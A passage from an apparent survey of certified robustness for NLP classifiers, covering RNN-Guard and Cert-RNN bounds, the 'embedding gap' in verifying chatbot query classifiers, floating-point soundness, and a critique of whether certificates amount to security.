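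RNN-Guard builds on the zonotopes of Cert-RNN and tightens their bounds. Zonotopes record how quantities depend on one another, but their limits can be needlessly wide. For example, when Cert-RNN encloses tanh over the range from −4 to 0, its lower line falls to −1.54, although tanh never goes below −1. RNN-Guard keeps a plain interval alongside each zonotope and uses whichever limit is tighter. On one film-review LSTM, this raised the share of certified texts from 6.8% to 14.8% without changing the model, and certification still took about 74 seconds for the whole test set.

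Zhang and colleagues also used these bounds for training. The table shows their results for film-review LSTMs with 32 hidden units, when the attacker can change every number in every word's embedding by up to 0.03:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.65% | 62.14% |
| POPQORN, adapted for training | 0.97% | 38.91% |
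| Cert-RNN | 0.69% | 36.19% |
| RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 67.61% |

The models trained with POPQORN and Cert-RNN did worse under attack than the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training against changes to one frame, a setting they chose for POPQORN when they adapted it. The certified figures favour RNN-Guard because it was trained with the same bounds that were used for certification. The adversarially trained model may be robust on many of the texts that RNN-Guard could not certify.

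### Embeddings and meaning

The attacker in these tests changes the numbers in an embedding, but a real attacker has to write words. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of embedding space and the sentences they are meant to represent.

They measured it on two collections of short queries. In one, people ask whether they are talking to a robot, a question the law may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other contains medical questions, which a chatbot may need to recognise to avoid giving advice. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small ReLU network with 30 inputs classifies the vector.

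Casadio and colleagues drew a cube around each relevant query, which is a ball in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and counted how many cubes they could certify. They then generated new versions of the queries with typing errors, missing or repeated words, changed tenses and, for the medical queries, rephrasing. The table shows how many of these new sentences fell inside the regions:

| Region around each query | Robot queries: regions certified | Robot queries: new sentences inside | Medical queries: regions certified | Medical queries: new sentences inside |
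|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

When the cubes are small, nearly all the medical regions have certificates, but these regions contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences, so the proofs are valid but almost useless. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more sentences, but in 30 dimensions they have $10^{30}$ times the volume, and hardly any of the cubes can be certified.

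The last row shows the remedy that Casadio and colleagues propose. They alter a query several times, find the vectors of all the versions, and draw the smallest box that encloses them. Before drawing the boxes, they rotate the space to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most, so the boxes fit closely. For the medical queries, the boxes contain about as many new sentences as the wide cubes, but the verifier certified ten times as many of them.

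Casadio and colleagues raised the certified share further by using PGD to find the most harmful points inside the boxes and training the network on them. Marabou, a complete verifier based on Reluplex, then certified 45% of the boxes around robot queries, up from 12%, and 82% of those around medical queries, up from 62%. Accuracy on unaltered test queries fell by only about one point. Adding altered sentences to the training data instead did not help, and on the medical queries it lowered the certified share to 38%.

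These results still overstate how many new sentences the certificates protect, because they count sentences in boxes that the verifier could not certify. A single box around all the robot queries, trimmed to leave out other sentences, contains 51% of the new sentences, but nobody could certify it. If the new sentences were spread evenly over the smaller boxes, certifying 45% of those boxes would protect about 22% of the new sentences. Real users' wording may also fall outside the boxes more often than the new sentences do, because the new sentences come from the same kinds of edits that shaped the boxes.

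A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If a certified region contains both sentences, the certificate proves that the network gives them the same label, and so gets the second one wrong. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how often this happens along with the certified share.

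Lists of substitutes avoid empty regions, because every member of the set is a real text, but a substitution can still change the meaning. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer then changes, and a model certified to keep its old answer will be wrong.

### One input at a time

Certified accuracy is measured on a particular set of test inputs. Jia and colleagues' LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% on 1,000 reviews. For new reviews from the same source, the certified share should lie between about 60% and 66%, with 95% confidence. It could be very different for reviews from another source, such as restaurant reviews. Certified accuracy is also an average, and an attacker can choose to start from a text that the verifier cannot certify.

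The operator of a filter can produce a new certificate for each incoming text, which takes little computation with IBP. But an attacker may have already altered the text, and the operator does not have the original.

A norm-ball certificate can still help when the attacker has already altered the input. Suppose the operator certifies the received input at a radius of 0.5, and the attacker can move an input by at most 0.3. The original input then lies within the certified radius, so the model gives both versions the same answer and the attack fails even if nobody detects it.

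This argument can fail for word lists. "Horrific" may be on the list for "terrible" when "terrible" is not on the list for "horrific", because Jia and colleagues built the lists from each word's eight nearest neighbours. So if an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", a certificate for the received text might not cover the original. Making the lists symmetric would fix this but would also enlarge some perturbation sets.

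No useful classifier can be robust on every input, so we cannot avoid these difficulties by proving robustness for all inputs at once. If a classifier calls one input positive and another negative, then somewhere between them are two almost identical inputs that it labels differently. Lists of substitute words lead to a similar problem, because chains of substitutes link words as different as "good" and "bad".

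Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe methods that deal with this by letting the model decline to answer. Such a model never gives two different answers to inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, although it may give no answer to one or both. The proof uses a limit on how steeply the whole model's scores can change. These methods can be ten times as fast as randomized smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of model and often certify smaller changes. An attacker may still be able to change an input so that the model declines to answer.

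### When the program departs from the proof

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. The result depends on the order of the additions, which may differ between the verifier and the computer that runs the model.

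These rounding errors are usually tiny, but a search for the largest certified radius stops where the guaranteed lead is barely above zero. If that lead is 0.000001 and rounding can shift the scores by 0.00001, the proof may not hold for the model as it actually runs. Loose bounds give some protection because the true lead is usually larger than the guaranteed one, but an exact verifier lacks this margin. To keep the proof valid, a program can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and also allow for rounding in the model itself.

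Cullen and colleagues point to a precedent in differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on how much published statistics can reveal about one person. Researchers in that field found attacks that exploit floating-point rounding.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary mistakes. As published, Cert-RNN's search returns a radius slightly above the largest one that passed its check. The results for RNN-Guard contain a more puzzling discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues attacked their film-review models a second time with a tool that searches for an effective adaptive attack:

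| Model trained with RNN-Guard | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, 32 units | 65.29% | 61.37% |
| Simple recurrent network, 64 units | 64.05% | 62.12% |
| LSTM, 32 units | 65.29% | 56.80% |
| LSTM, 64 units | 63.85% | 55.89% |

For the same model, texts and limit, accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. Here it is lower in every row, and for two more models with a different recurrent design. The attack may have exceeded the limit of 0.03 or used different texts, or some of the certificates may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues took the attack results as confirmation of their defence.

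Anyone with the models could settle the question by finding a certified text on which the attack succeeded. If the attack's change to the text is within the certified limit, the certificate is false, so attacks are a useful test of verifiers.

Running two verifiers on the same problem is another check. On Casadio and colleagues' medical boxes, Marabou certified 82% and αβ-CROWN certified 88%. Since Marabou is complete, it probably ran out of time on some boxes, but an error in either verifier could produce the same difference. If one verifier certifies a box and the other finds a counterexample, running the network on the counterexample shows which is right.

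### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their central point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. An adversarial example can therefore have its own certificate, whose radius is the distance back to the correct answer. In their extreme example, a model always gives the same answer with 75% of the vote, so every input gets a certificate even though the model is useless.

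The objection is correct for a single certificate in use, where nobody knows the true label. It applies less to certified accuracy on a test set, which counts only correct answers. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the constant model would score 50%. Cullen and colleagues also accept that the answer stays the same if the attacker's changes are smaller than the certified radius. Their objection is strongest when the defender has no good reason to believe the changes will be that small.

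They go too far when they write that the only reliable, actionable information a certificate currently offers is its absence, because a missing certificate may only mean that the bounds were loose. Jia and colleagues' LSTM trained with random substitutions had no certificate for any unaltered test review, so an operator who treated a missing certificate as a sign of attack would have flagged them all.

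Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who learns that an input has a certified radius of 0.4 can skip all smaller changes and search among larger ones. This speeds up the search but does not create new adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret, but a white-box attacker could run the verifier anyway, so secrecy protects mainly against attackers who do not know the model.

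Their third argument concerns attackers who measure changes with a different norm. They write that such an attacker can negate any certificate, but their own theorem is less severe. For an input of $d$ numbers, a certificate with radius $r_p$ in the $\ell_p$ norm still covers every change in the $\ell_q$ norm up to

$$r_q = \min\big(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\, 1\big)\, r_p$$

If an embedding of 300 numbers has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the certificate also covers all $\ell_1$ changes up to 0.5, but $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 0.029. Converting between norms in this way does not help with changes that norms describe badly, such as an inserted word or a rotated picture.

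Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates could lead to "security theater", in which an operator hears the word "guarantee" and neglects other protections. A radius of 2, for instance, means little to someone who does not know how far apart ordinary inputs are. This danger is plausible, but how often it occurs is unknown, and Cullen and colleagues call for research on how such wording affects users' expectations. They accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit.

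Most of these objections apply equally to a failed attack. A search through lists of synonyms does not test misspellings, a result on one set of reviews may not hold for another, and an operator can be overconfident about either. But a valid certificate covers its whole perturbation set, so a critic only has to look for what lies outside it. Jia and colleagues could count the words without substitutes, and Casadio and colleagues could count the sentences inside each cube. After a failed attack, a critic also has to ask what the search missed inside the set, and usually cannot find out.
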